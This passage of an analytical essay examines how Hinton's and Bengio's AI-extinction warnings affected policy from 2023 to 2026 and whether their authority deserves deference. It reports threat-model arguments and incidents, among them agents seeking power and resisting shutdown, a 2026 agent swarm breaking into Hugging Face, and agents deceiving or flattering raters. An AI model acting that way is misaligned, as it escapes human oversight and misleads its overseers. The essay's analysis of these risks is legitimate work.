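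Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI" and said that listing his awards would take the rest of the afternoon. The official record, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), also contains a rare account by a politician of how the warnings affected him. Blumenthal said the witnesses' written testimony had, in a way, reinforced people's nightmares about an AI out of control. He then mentioned human extinction and the many experts "who know firsthand the potential for harm".

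Bengio's testimony may have reinforced a fear that already existed. Blumenthal said that voters at home kept telling him AI was "scary", and that many of them had been frightened by a faked recording of his voice that he had played at an earlier hearing. Bengio was also one of three witnesses, along with Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Of the three senators who made opening statements, only Blumenthal brought up extinction. Josh Hawley named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and Amy Klobuchar was most interested in elections.

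Blumenthal wanted the hearings to lead to "real laws, enforceable laws", including licences for companies that develop high-risk AI. Congress did not pass them. The strongest federal measure of 2023 was Biden's executive order of 30 October, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed also said that voice cloning and fake images of Biden and his dog had alarmed the president. This is one official's anecdote, but it suggests that scientists' warnings were not the only influence on Biden. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

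### London in 2023

The evidence that the scientists influenced policy is stronger in Britain, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered the 2023 statement within a day and later quoted it as a reason for his policy. But he too had begun acting on AI before the statement. On 24 April 2023, a week before the news about Hinton, his government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Perrigo (2025), in *Ground zero for AI safety*, places the meeting in the aftermath of ChatGPT's success.

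Sunak discussed existential threats with three company heads six days before the 2023 statement, and all three then signed it. So nobody can cleanly separate the influence of the scientists who signed from that of the companies.

The statement clearly obliged Sunak to respond in public. He shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking "very carefully" at it. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him telling broadcasters that people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted them to be reassured. He mentioned his meeting with the executives as evidence that he was dealing with the problem. LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reported that on 7 June, before a visit to Biden, he again referred to experts who compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while promising to avoid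 "scaremongering".

Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety during that trip. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) says that policymakers were "in a state of panic" after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the 2023 statement. The timing suggests that the signatories contributed to the summit. But governments seldom come up with a summit and clear it with their allies in eight days, so the statement probably gave urgency and a theme to something officials were already considering.

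In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the 2023 statement in full and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", without naming Hinton or Bengio (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never materialise. He said he was acting anyway because many of "the biggest developers of this technology" were warning about their own products, and he thought leaders had a duty to respond.

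This is the most direct testimony from any head of government that the endorsements mattered. Its argument is about who builds AI and does not involve prizes. It applies to Altman and Amodei at least as well as to Hinton, and rather poorly to Bengio, a professor who had never run an AI company like theirs. A politician may also publicly give the reason that sounds best rather than the one that persuaded him.

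Other officials explained the policy without mentioning the signatories. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, told a committee of MPs that it was important to look at risks because officials expected AI to become more capable within a year, but nobody knew by how much. That reason did not depend on Hinton's departure from Google. The government had also made its own assessment, which was less alarming than Hinton's. City A.M.'s *No10* reports that a paper prepared for the summit found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and that experts in the Government Office for Science considered one "highly unlikely".

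The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries attending, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Governments and companies agreed on a plan to test new models before release, and Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute. Some participants wanted to go further and make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding, and others suggested requiring developers to prove some models safe before releasing them. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists both ideas among the subjects for later meetings.

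Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the results near the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks before, but still expected technical and commercial forces to drive AI's development more than political ones. Sunak had quoted a warning of human extinction in his speech to the Royal Society, and had also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Quartz reported after the summit that the country had no plans for specific AI legislation, and British developers were under no new legal duty as a result of the warning.

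The AI risk claim did not fully dominate even the summit's agenda. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, delegates thought that current systems were fairly easy to control and "do not present an existential risk". In a speech at the American embassy, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not existential for an older person to lose health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit met at the British Library because they were not invited.

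The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that existential concerns dominated debate in 2023 and often drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing old ones. If so, the endorsements may have made legislation less likely. Hoes and Gilardi did not find consistent signs of such a distraction among the public in their experiments. But the Bletchley summit had only two days and a limited number of places, and its focus on existential risk left fewer of them for people concerned with other issues. It is less clear that the excluded groups would have obtained laws from Sunak, who opposed early regulation of any kind.

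The clearest sign of Bengio's personal influence is that the British government commissioned him to chair an international scientific report on advanced AI, later known as the International AI Safety Report. In the Chair's Summary, the government introduced him as a "Turing Award-winning" scientist. A chair whom dozens of governments will accept needs a distinction that officials can recognise without having an opinion about neural networks, and the Turing Award is one. The appointment gave Bengio a standing role in the process, so his influence no longer depended on open letters. Hinton also had access to government, but it gained him less. He told the BBC in 2024 that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income to help people who lose their jobs to AI, but the government had no plans to introduce one.

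### California's SB 1047

The four scientists split two against two over SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Its final version would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The plan had to guard against "critical harm", such as a cyberattack or a weapon that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought penalties in court from developers who broke the rules.

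Hinton and Bengio supported the bill in a letter of August 2024, together with Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They considered its requirements a bare minimum. Wiener's office quoted Hinton and Bengio in press releases and called them the "godfathers of AI". The Center for AI Safety, which had collected the signatures for the 2023 warning, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm.

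LeCun and Ng opposed the bill, arguing that legislators should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker cannot foresee whether it will drive a blender or a guided bomb. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for the image collection used to demonstrate AlexNet's abilities, had recently founded her own AI company. She also opposed the bill, in an article in Fortune. She warned that developers would hold back their models for fear of being punished for other people's misuse, and that universities and open-source projects, which share their models freely, would suffer most.

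Politicians on both sides now had a famous scientist to cite. Wiener had the support of scientists known as the "godfathers" of AI. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, came out against the bill on 16 August and referred readers to Li, whom she called the "Godmother of AI" and California's top AI academic. When both sides have such experts, legislators can choose a position first and then find an expert who supports it, so citing an expert is no longer good evidence that the expert influenced them.

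The legislature passed the bill by large majorities at the end of August. The letter from Hinton and Bengio may have helped, but the state senate had already approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. Many of the summer's amendments responded to companies' objections. After Wiener partly adopted its suggestions, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The AI Now Institute observes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and only fifteen months later lobbied against a minor safety provision.

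Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

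Newsom's second objection resembles LeCun and Ng's argument about uses and technology, but the companies had made the same argument, and he was also considering their economic weight. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he did not side with LeCun and Ng on the danger itself. He clearly accepted Hinton and Bengio's concern while rejecting the law they wanted.

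On the same day, Newsom announced that Li and two other scholars would help the state develop better rules, and his office called her the "godmother of AI". In a June 2025 report, her group recommended more transparency from developers. Wiener based a milder bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits. Li's prestige seems to have counted for more in Sacramento than Hinton's and Bengio's combined, although her recommendations were also easier for the governor and the companies to accept.

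### New York and the superintelligence statement

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as they had supported SB 1047, and this time the bill became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Starting in 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The two laureates got a law, but the provisions that survived were largely those for which California had already set a precedent.

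In October 2025, while Hochul was considering the bill, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for something far more drastic, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio were among the first signatories, along with Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Two months later Hochul signed a law about safety plans and incident reports. Large demands sometimes make smaller ones look moderate, but there is no sign that the statement had that effect on the bill in Albany.

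Opponents of such laws tend to attribute them to money. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the foundation Open Philanthropy for funding groups concerned with AI risk. Fortune (2025) reports his criticism and the foundation's reply that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Sacks had close ties to venture capital and was arguing for the policy he had been hired to promote. But Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, and Politico reported in October 2023 that an organisation backed by the foundation was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

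The scientists' influence on policy is therefore hard to separate from the advocates'. The advocates paid for staff, drafted texts and found sponsors for bills, and the scientists lent their names. In 2016 the same movement lacked those endorsements, and the White House set its concerns aside. In California it had both the endorsements and the advocates' work behind its bill, but the governor vetoed it.

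### Warnings to governments in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, a warning could reach lawmakers without a laureate behind it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, set off an online panic in September. Millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and according to Axios the question became urgent for lawmakers and investors too. Coxon lacked Hinton's prestige, but he had just left a leading laboratory, as Hinton had in 2023. Perhaps both men drew attention because they were insiders who gave up their jobs. The risk estimates, which many researchers shared, also alarmed Coxon's readers, and three years of warnings from Hinton and Bengio had helped make such estimates common.

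In November Hinton reportedly warned EU leaders. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced that Britain would seek an international agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. Bengio had been making a similar case for three years, but company heads and other researchers had too, so the similarity does not show where Burnham got the idea.

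Three years earlier, Sunak had quoted the scientists' warning but declined to legislate. Burnham treated loss of control as a central problem of government and did not suggest it was nothing to worry about. But Business Quarter (2026) reported that he, too, wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September.

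## The case for giving the pioneers' warnings extra weight

Some people think a warning about AI from Hinton or Bengio should persuade a listener more than the same warning from another intelligent person. Both men are fairly modest about their own judgment. Hinton has called his estimate of the danger a gut feeling, and Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he was not an ethics expert and "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". But they give reasons for their warnings, and how far anyone should defer to them depends partly on those reasons.

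### Hinton's reasons

According to MIT Sloan, Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. That month Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Language models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM had improved quickly, and he had come to believe that digital systems learn in a way that brains cannot match.

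In CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton summarizes the argument himself, beginning with hardware. Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that a program does exactly the same thing on any of them, but this takes a lot of energy. A learning machine could instead run on low-power analog hardware and exploit the quirks of its own components. Its knowledge would then work on no other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls such computation "mortal", and brains have the same limitation. People can pass on knowledge only by talking or demonstrating while others try to imitate them, and Bengio cites a figure of about 39 bits per second for speech.

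Digital networks can share knowledge directly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one network, with identical connection strengths, and gives each copy different text. Each copy computes small changes to its connections that would have reduced its errors on that text. Because a given connection does the same job in every copy, the company can average the proposed changes and apply the result to all the copies. The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from text that only the others read. People cannot share knowledge this way because the connections in one brain do not correspond to those in another. Fortune reported that Hinton compared such copies to 10,000 people who all know whatever one of them learns.

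Digital machines can also use backpropagation, which in Hinton's view scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. He had spent years looking for a procedure that a brain might use. According to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on an online forum, he became concerned when his work on one such procedure convinced him that backpropagation would be better. Language models seemed to support this. He told the May conference that they had fewer connections than a brain but held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge.

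The part about copying is uncontroversial, since companies already train large networks on many processors at once. But it shows only how quickly a system can gain knowledge. A system could know more than any person and still have worse judgment, and even one with better judgment would not necessarily be dangerous.

Hinton bases his warning on how AI agents would pursue goals. In an interview published as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he explained that an agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport. Agents will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and to resist being switched off because they would then achieve nothing. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, quotes Hinton as saying that nobody knows how to prevent AI systems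 from wanting control. In the 2025 interview, Hinton put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at roughly 20 percent.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom made much the same argument about goals years earlier. Hinton added the comparison of brains with computers, which gives a reason to expect the problem sooner than he once did.

### Bengio's reasons

Bengio knew the argument about goals for years before he acted on it. He read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it came out and understood its warning about losing control of superhuman AI. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he admits to "somehow looking the other way" (Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*).

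When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by what it could do. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although OpenAI had probably only used more computing power and more or better data. He had also been working for two years on a method that might supply the reasoning ability still missing. By August 2023 he was 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He had also started reading about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

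Bengio suggests that other researchers disagree partly because they want to believe that their work does good, so they brush aside the thought that it could be greatly destructive, or look for reassuring arguments. This may well be true of some sceptics, but it is not evidence against their conclusion, since they would want reassurance whether or not the danger was real. Bengio concedes that biases probably affect his own thinking too, and mentions how often he thinks of his 20-month-old grandson. He criticises both people who are certain of doom and those who ridicule the idea as science fiction.

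Bengio had laid out the danger step by step that May in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could also copy itself and pool what the copies learned. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own, and unless those goals strictly included human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm. A murderous person might order it to do so, or its makers might describe a task badly. For example, a system told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle.

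Bengio acknowledges that this argument shows only that someone could build such a system. The size of the risk depends on whether researchers first find a reliable way to control it and whether companies wait for them to do so.

Bengio responded to sceptics of AI risk in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024). Some sceptics expect companies to build only well-behaved systems. Bengio replies that a safety rule written in ordinary language has loopholes, and that a system whose goal conflicts with the rule will tend to find them, as a company's lawyers do with the tax code. Others expect good AI systems to outnumber and defeat bad ones. He replies that the attacker can choose the weapon, and might develop a germ in secret and release it before anyone has a cure.

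Another objection is that the worry resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on a tiny probability. Bengio answers that the probability is not tiny, because the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. He trusts that figure "to some extent", as one might trust economists' long-term predictions, because experts' intuitions draw on what they know.

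This is in some tension with Bengio's complaint that many sceptics offer intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning. He argues that the two sides do not need equally strong evidence because, with extinction at stake, people who say there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. This is a reasonable argument for precaution, but someone can accept it without believing that Bengio estimates the probability any better than LeCun.

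### Their warnings in late 2026

In 2023 Bengio and Hinton argued mostly from what future systems might do, but by autumn 2026 they could cite incidents. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source platform. Bengio traced such behaviour to training in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Developers first train a model to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. They then reward it for completing tasks and for pleasing human raters, which it can do by flattering or deceiving them. Bengio expected the misbehaviour to worsen as systems improve, unless developers change the principles of training.

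Yoshua Bengio told the news agency AFP that people were "losing control" of AI, and that the destruction of humanity was one extreme possibility. He wanted treaties and institutions to govern AI, as they do nuclear weapons (RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026)). In November, Hinton told a Toronto audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton now thought superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. He compared people supervising it to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

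Anyone can now read about the incidents in which agents pursued goals nobody gave them, so there is less need to take the pioneers' word that this happens. Whether such agents could one day escape human control altogether is still a matter of judgment. There are four main reasons to trust Hinton's and Bengio's judgment on this question.

### Knowledge of how the systems learn

Hinton and Bengio have each worked on neural networks for more than three decades. That experience is relevant because it is hard to inspect what a network has learned. In an interview for a history project (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), Hinton recalled that every new way of displaying what went on inside a network had shown him that his beliefs about it were wrong. Someone with that experience has good reason to doubt a developer who promises that a much larger network will follow instructions.

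*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* accepts this point but finds that it supports less than people suppose. Thousands of other researchers also understand deep learning, and those who build the newest models know more about them than Hinton and Bengio do. The essay counts only one major paper by any of the three Turing laureates in the previous five years. The laureates also did not foresee recent progress. Bengio writes that most AI researchers, including him, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to take decades.

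Around the time Geoffrey Hinton won his Nobel Prize, a participant in the forum discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* wondered whether he had seen something at Google that the public had not. If he had, the reasons he gives don't rely on it, and anyone can examine them.

Bengio also points to a limit of his training. AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments before drawing conclusions, he writes, but nobody has experience with machines more intelligent than people. Judging the danger therefore takes reasoning closer to that of social scientists. Critics go further and accuse the pioneers of epistemic trespassing, or passing judgment in a field where one lacks the evidence or skills. But even if the pioneers are trespassing when they make claims about companies and governments, Hinton and Bengio remain well placed to judge whether anyone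 knows how to control what a network learns.

### A minority view that proved right

When Hinton arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, almost everyone there told him that neural networks were a waste of time. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, kept trying to persuade him that his work was nonsense, often in shouting matches. Hinton would promise to switch to the dominant approach, symbolic AI, if he couldn't make networks work in six months, and then ask for another six. Bengio and LeCun later joined the minority working on neural networks, and all three kept at it through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for The New Yorker, said in a radio interview that Hinton is important partly because he kept working when nobody thought the technology would succeed, and was proved right.

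Hinton was right once about neural networks when nearly everyone disagreed, which is some evidence of good judgment, especially if he saw why the majority was wrong, as he says he did. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do certain simple things. Other students took this as proof that all networks would fail, although nobody had shown it for deeper ones. Researchers also assumed for years that training would get stuck on poor solutions, and hardly anyone checked. However, this account comes from the side that won the dispute, half a century later.

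*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* objects that the pioneers chose the right method for the wrong reasons. They favoured neural networks because brains are made of neurons. According to the essay, the networks probably succeeded because they represent each thing with a long list of numbers, which can capture many features at once. Backpropagation, which trains them, bears little resemblance to the way brains learn. If so, the pioneers were partly lucky, and their success is weaker evidence that they can predict what networks will do next.

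A commenter replied that the pioneers wanted to imitate the brain because of what it can do, and that they did find networks with impressive abilities. Perhaps the brain also owes its abilities to rich representations. The essay's author answered that the pioneers had still not worked out from first principles that the method would improve with more data and computing power, but conceded that this was a demanding standard.

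The commenter has the stronger argument, at least about Hinton. Hinton told Galanos that since the early 1980s he had argued for representing words as patterns of activity across many units, which is very close to the feature that the essay credits for the success. Bengio's 2003 network also learned representations of words. So both men took inspiration from the brain, but they also understood a good part of why the method would work.

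The record has other weaknesses as evidence. Many researchers spend decades on an unpopular idea, and the public hears mostly about the few who succeed. Hinton was right about the direction of the field but far too optimistic about the timing. The six months he kept asking for became decades, and the urgency of his present warning depends on timing. The warning also departs from the intuition that made him famous. He backed networks because they resembled brains, and he is alarmed because he now thinks their differences from brains make them better. Changing his mind after 50 years speaks well of his honesty, but his earlier success doesn't show that the new belief is correct.

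LeCun shares the record as well, so it cannot tell anyone whether to believe him or Hinton.

### Speaking against their own interest

People usually trust a warning more when the person giving it has something to lose. Hinton gave up a job at Google and told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he had not. Bengio denies feeling "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline claimed, but he did tell the BBC that the change was hard for someone who had built a career and identity around doing good.

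Hinton's sacrifice was probably more personal than financial. He was 75 when he left Google, where he had worked half time. In the 2024 interview he said that he had left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. Google had bought his company for $44 million a decade earlier, according to Rothman. The warnings also made him much more famous, and a scientist who says that his invention could end the world implies that it is extremely powerful.

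Bengio's incentives have changed. When he called his own research programme into question in 2023, he had little obvious to gain. According to RTL Today, the governments of Canada and Germany awarded 300 million Canadian dollars to his nonprofit, LawZero, in September 2026. He had reached his conclusions years before, so there is no reason to think that the money influenced them. But his recent warnings support the case for funding LawZero, so they no longer count as statements against his interest.

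A warning shows only that the speaker believes it, even if the speaker gave something up to issue it. Its weight as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the AI risk claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener gives the claim a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If Hinton would have issued the warning for money or fame in either case, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10 percent. Now suppose Hinton is sincere, and had a 60 percent chance of becoming convinced if the claim were true and a 40 percent chance if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the listener should move to about 14 percent. These numbers are made up, but they show that sincerity has a limited effect, because it lets Hinton's judgment count as evidence without making that judgment more accurate.

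### An answer to ridicule

Hinton told Galanos that he concentrated on the existential threat because many people were calling it science fiction and saying that language models understood nothing. His prestige is useful for countering such dismissals, even to someone who doubts his forecasts. As a participant in the 2024 forum discussion said, Hinton's concerns are evidence that worrying "isn't silly", rather than evidence that it is correct. His presence among those who worry makes it hard to dismiss them all as ignorant of the technology or as businessmen promoting their investments.

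This argument only removes a reason for dismissing the claim, namely the old charge that no serious machine learning scientist was worried, and that charge was an exaggeration. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) had listed Hinton among the names that made the concern look respectable. Anyone who knew that list learned less from Hinton's 2023 announcement than the general public did.

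In the same response, MIRI wrote that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once people have heard the reasons for a claim, they need not put much weight on how credible the speaker initially seemed. This works best for people who can judge the reasons. An AI researcher who has studied Hinton's comparison of brains and computers learns little more from his Nobel Prize. A layperson may follow every step and still be unable to tell whether an expert would spot a mistake, so for them it still matters that Hinton believes the argument.

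*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes a friend of the author's who had found the arguments for AI risk unconvincing until Hinton spoke out in May 2023. The author thinks the friend was right to give the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but changed their view too much on one man's word. Physicists could predict what an atomic bomb would do, but the author thinks nobody has comparable expertise about the future of AI.

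## The case that building AI is not training in judging its dangers

Only part of the AI risk claim concerns neural networks, and some critics argue that decades of machine learning research do not prepare anyone to judge the rest. These critics do not necessarily agree with LeCun and Ng about the danger, and some are very worried about AI.

### Ballantyne on epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne set out the standard version of this complaint in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). He treats a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university subject. He defines experts in a field as people who have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well, whatever prizes or posts they hold. Experts can still be wrong, so he counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many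 of Newton's views were mistaken.

A trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgment in another while lacking its evidence, its skills or both. A statistician who can evaluate drug trials may not have read the ones in question, and a patient who has read them all may lack the training to notice which were badly designed. Hinton could learn much of the evidence on arms control by reading its history for a few months, but he might still lack a historian's skill in weighing it.

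Trespassing is hardest to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. His examples include the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The AI risk claim raises such a question. A machine learning scientist who answers it doesn't appear to be trespassing, because part of the question does belong to machine learning.

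According to Ballantyne, people who realise they are trespassing have reason to be less confident in their answer, unless they have a good defence. He considers three defences. The other field may have nothing relevant to add, as most scientists believe about astrology. The trespasser's own evidence may be strong enough to settle the question on its own, or the trespasser's skills may carry over to the new field.

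Hinton and Bengio can't argue that other fields have nothing to add, because economics and political science clearly bear on how companies and governments behave in a race. They also can't argue that the technical evidence settles the matter, because Bengio and LeCun would probably not still disagree if it did. The remaining defence is that their skills carry over to judging AI's dangers, and whether they do is partly a question for psychologists.

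Psychologists have studied such transfers for more than a century, and Ballantyne draws on their experiments. In one from 1941, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at a target under water. Water bends light, so the target was not where it seemed to be. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had heard an explanation of refraction needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target. Someone who understands how today's networks learn might likewise adjust quickly to more capable ones. But Ballantyne adds that if the boys had to shoot into a liquid with different properties, there would be no telling how they would do. Nobody knows whether a superintelligent system would be similar enough to today's networks for an understanding of them to carry over.

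In another study, Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school students to make sense of conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians from other fields did better than the students. By analogy, one would expect Hinton to judge AI risk better than a layperson but less well than a specialist, if any existed. However, all historians learn to question their sources, and it is less clear which habit learned in machine learning would help someone predict the behaviour of governments.

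Other experiments were more discouraging. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure. When experimenters told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number, applying arithmetic to a problem where it was useless.

Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should not trust their skills in a new field until they have a record of good judgments there. This test is hard to meet for anyone who predicts human extinction, because nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. The evidence for the test is also rather thin, since studies of schoolchildren and of people solving puzzles in a laboratory may reveal little about how a scientist reasons after months of reading and argument.

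### Pauling and Seitz

Linus Pauling, Ballantyne's main example, won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested these claims and found that the vitamin had neither effect, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin C manufacturers funded his public campaign for the vitamin and made fortunes.

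Pauling and Hinton both made dramatic claims beyond the work that had won them their prizes, and the public listened partly because of the prizes. But AI risk is much closer to Hinton's research than cancer treatment was to Pauling's. Hinton also calls his estimate a gut feeling, whereas Pauling attacked the people who contradicted him. The most important difference is that researchers could test Pauling's claim, while nobody can run a trial of human extinction. Hinton has therefore not dismissed any trial that went against him, which counts in favour of his honesty, but if he is wrong, no experiment is likely to correct him soon.

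The physicist Frederick Seitz was an expert on solids and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1984 he and two other physicists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. *From nuclear winter to climate change* (Oreskes, 2015) recounts how the three men disputed the evidence first for nuclear winter and then for climate change. They insisted that scientists had not reached a consensus and that the media owed dissenters equal time. The Academy eventually took the unusual step of publicly refuting its former president's position on climate.

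Seitz also worked as a consultant for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. An NYU review of *Merchants of Doubt*, by Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes him as knowing "next to nothing" about the science of tobacco's harms. But because he had led the Academy and Rockefeller University, people outside science found him credible on any scientific subject.

Seitz is like Hinton mainly in how organisations used his name. The tobacco industry needed a distinguished scientist and apparently cared little about his field. The Center for AI Safety likewise cited a Turing Award for cryptography in its press release to support a warning about AI. But Seitz contradicted a large body of research by specialists, and no comparable body of research shows that Hinton is wrong. Seitz also helped an industry resist regulation, while Hinton wants governments to regulate the industry he used to work in.

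Pauling and Seitz are famous examples because they were wrong. The economist Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, replies to Ballantyne with a list of outsiders who were right. It includes the mathematician John von Neumann, who contributed to economics, the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped explain the Challenger disaster, and the writer Zeynep Tufekci, who challenged official advice on masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Neither set of examples shows how often eminent scientists go wrong outside their fields. Measuring that would require counting all their ventures, including the many forgotten ones.

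### Referred expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use a more favorable term than trespassing, *referred expertise*, for skill in one field that a person applies in another. The analogy is with referred pain, such as leg pain caused by a back injury. They introduced the term to explain how people manage very large scientific projects. These managers make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and they seem to do it better if they have done research in a related science.

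Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, divide referred expertise into two abilities. The first is technical, as when a high-energy physicist applies methods from that field to gravitational waves. This works only if the physicist has learned enough about gravitational waves to discuss them competently with the people who study them. The second is skill in judging scientists. An experienced manager knows that researchers often claim that the method they champion is simple and ready to use and that rival methods will fail, and knows when to discount such claims.

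A scientist can acquire the technical ability needed to judge AI's dangers through study, and Bengio has had the chance to do so in his work on AI safety since 2023. Hinton's public work since then seems to have been mostly talks and interviews, which are weaker evidence that he has learned another field.

Both men are probably skilled at judging scientists. They have listened for decades to colleagues who promised that a method would soon work, so they are well placed to evaluate an AI company's assurance that it will be able to control its next model. They have not had the same practice judging generals or trade negotiators. Scientists know best only on a limited range of technical matters close to their own work, as Physics World explained in a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans.

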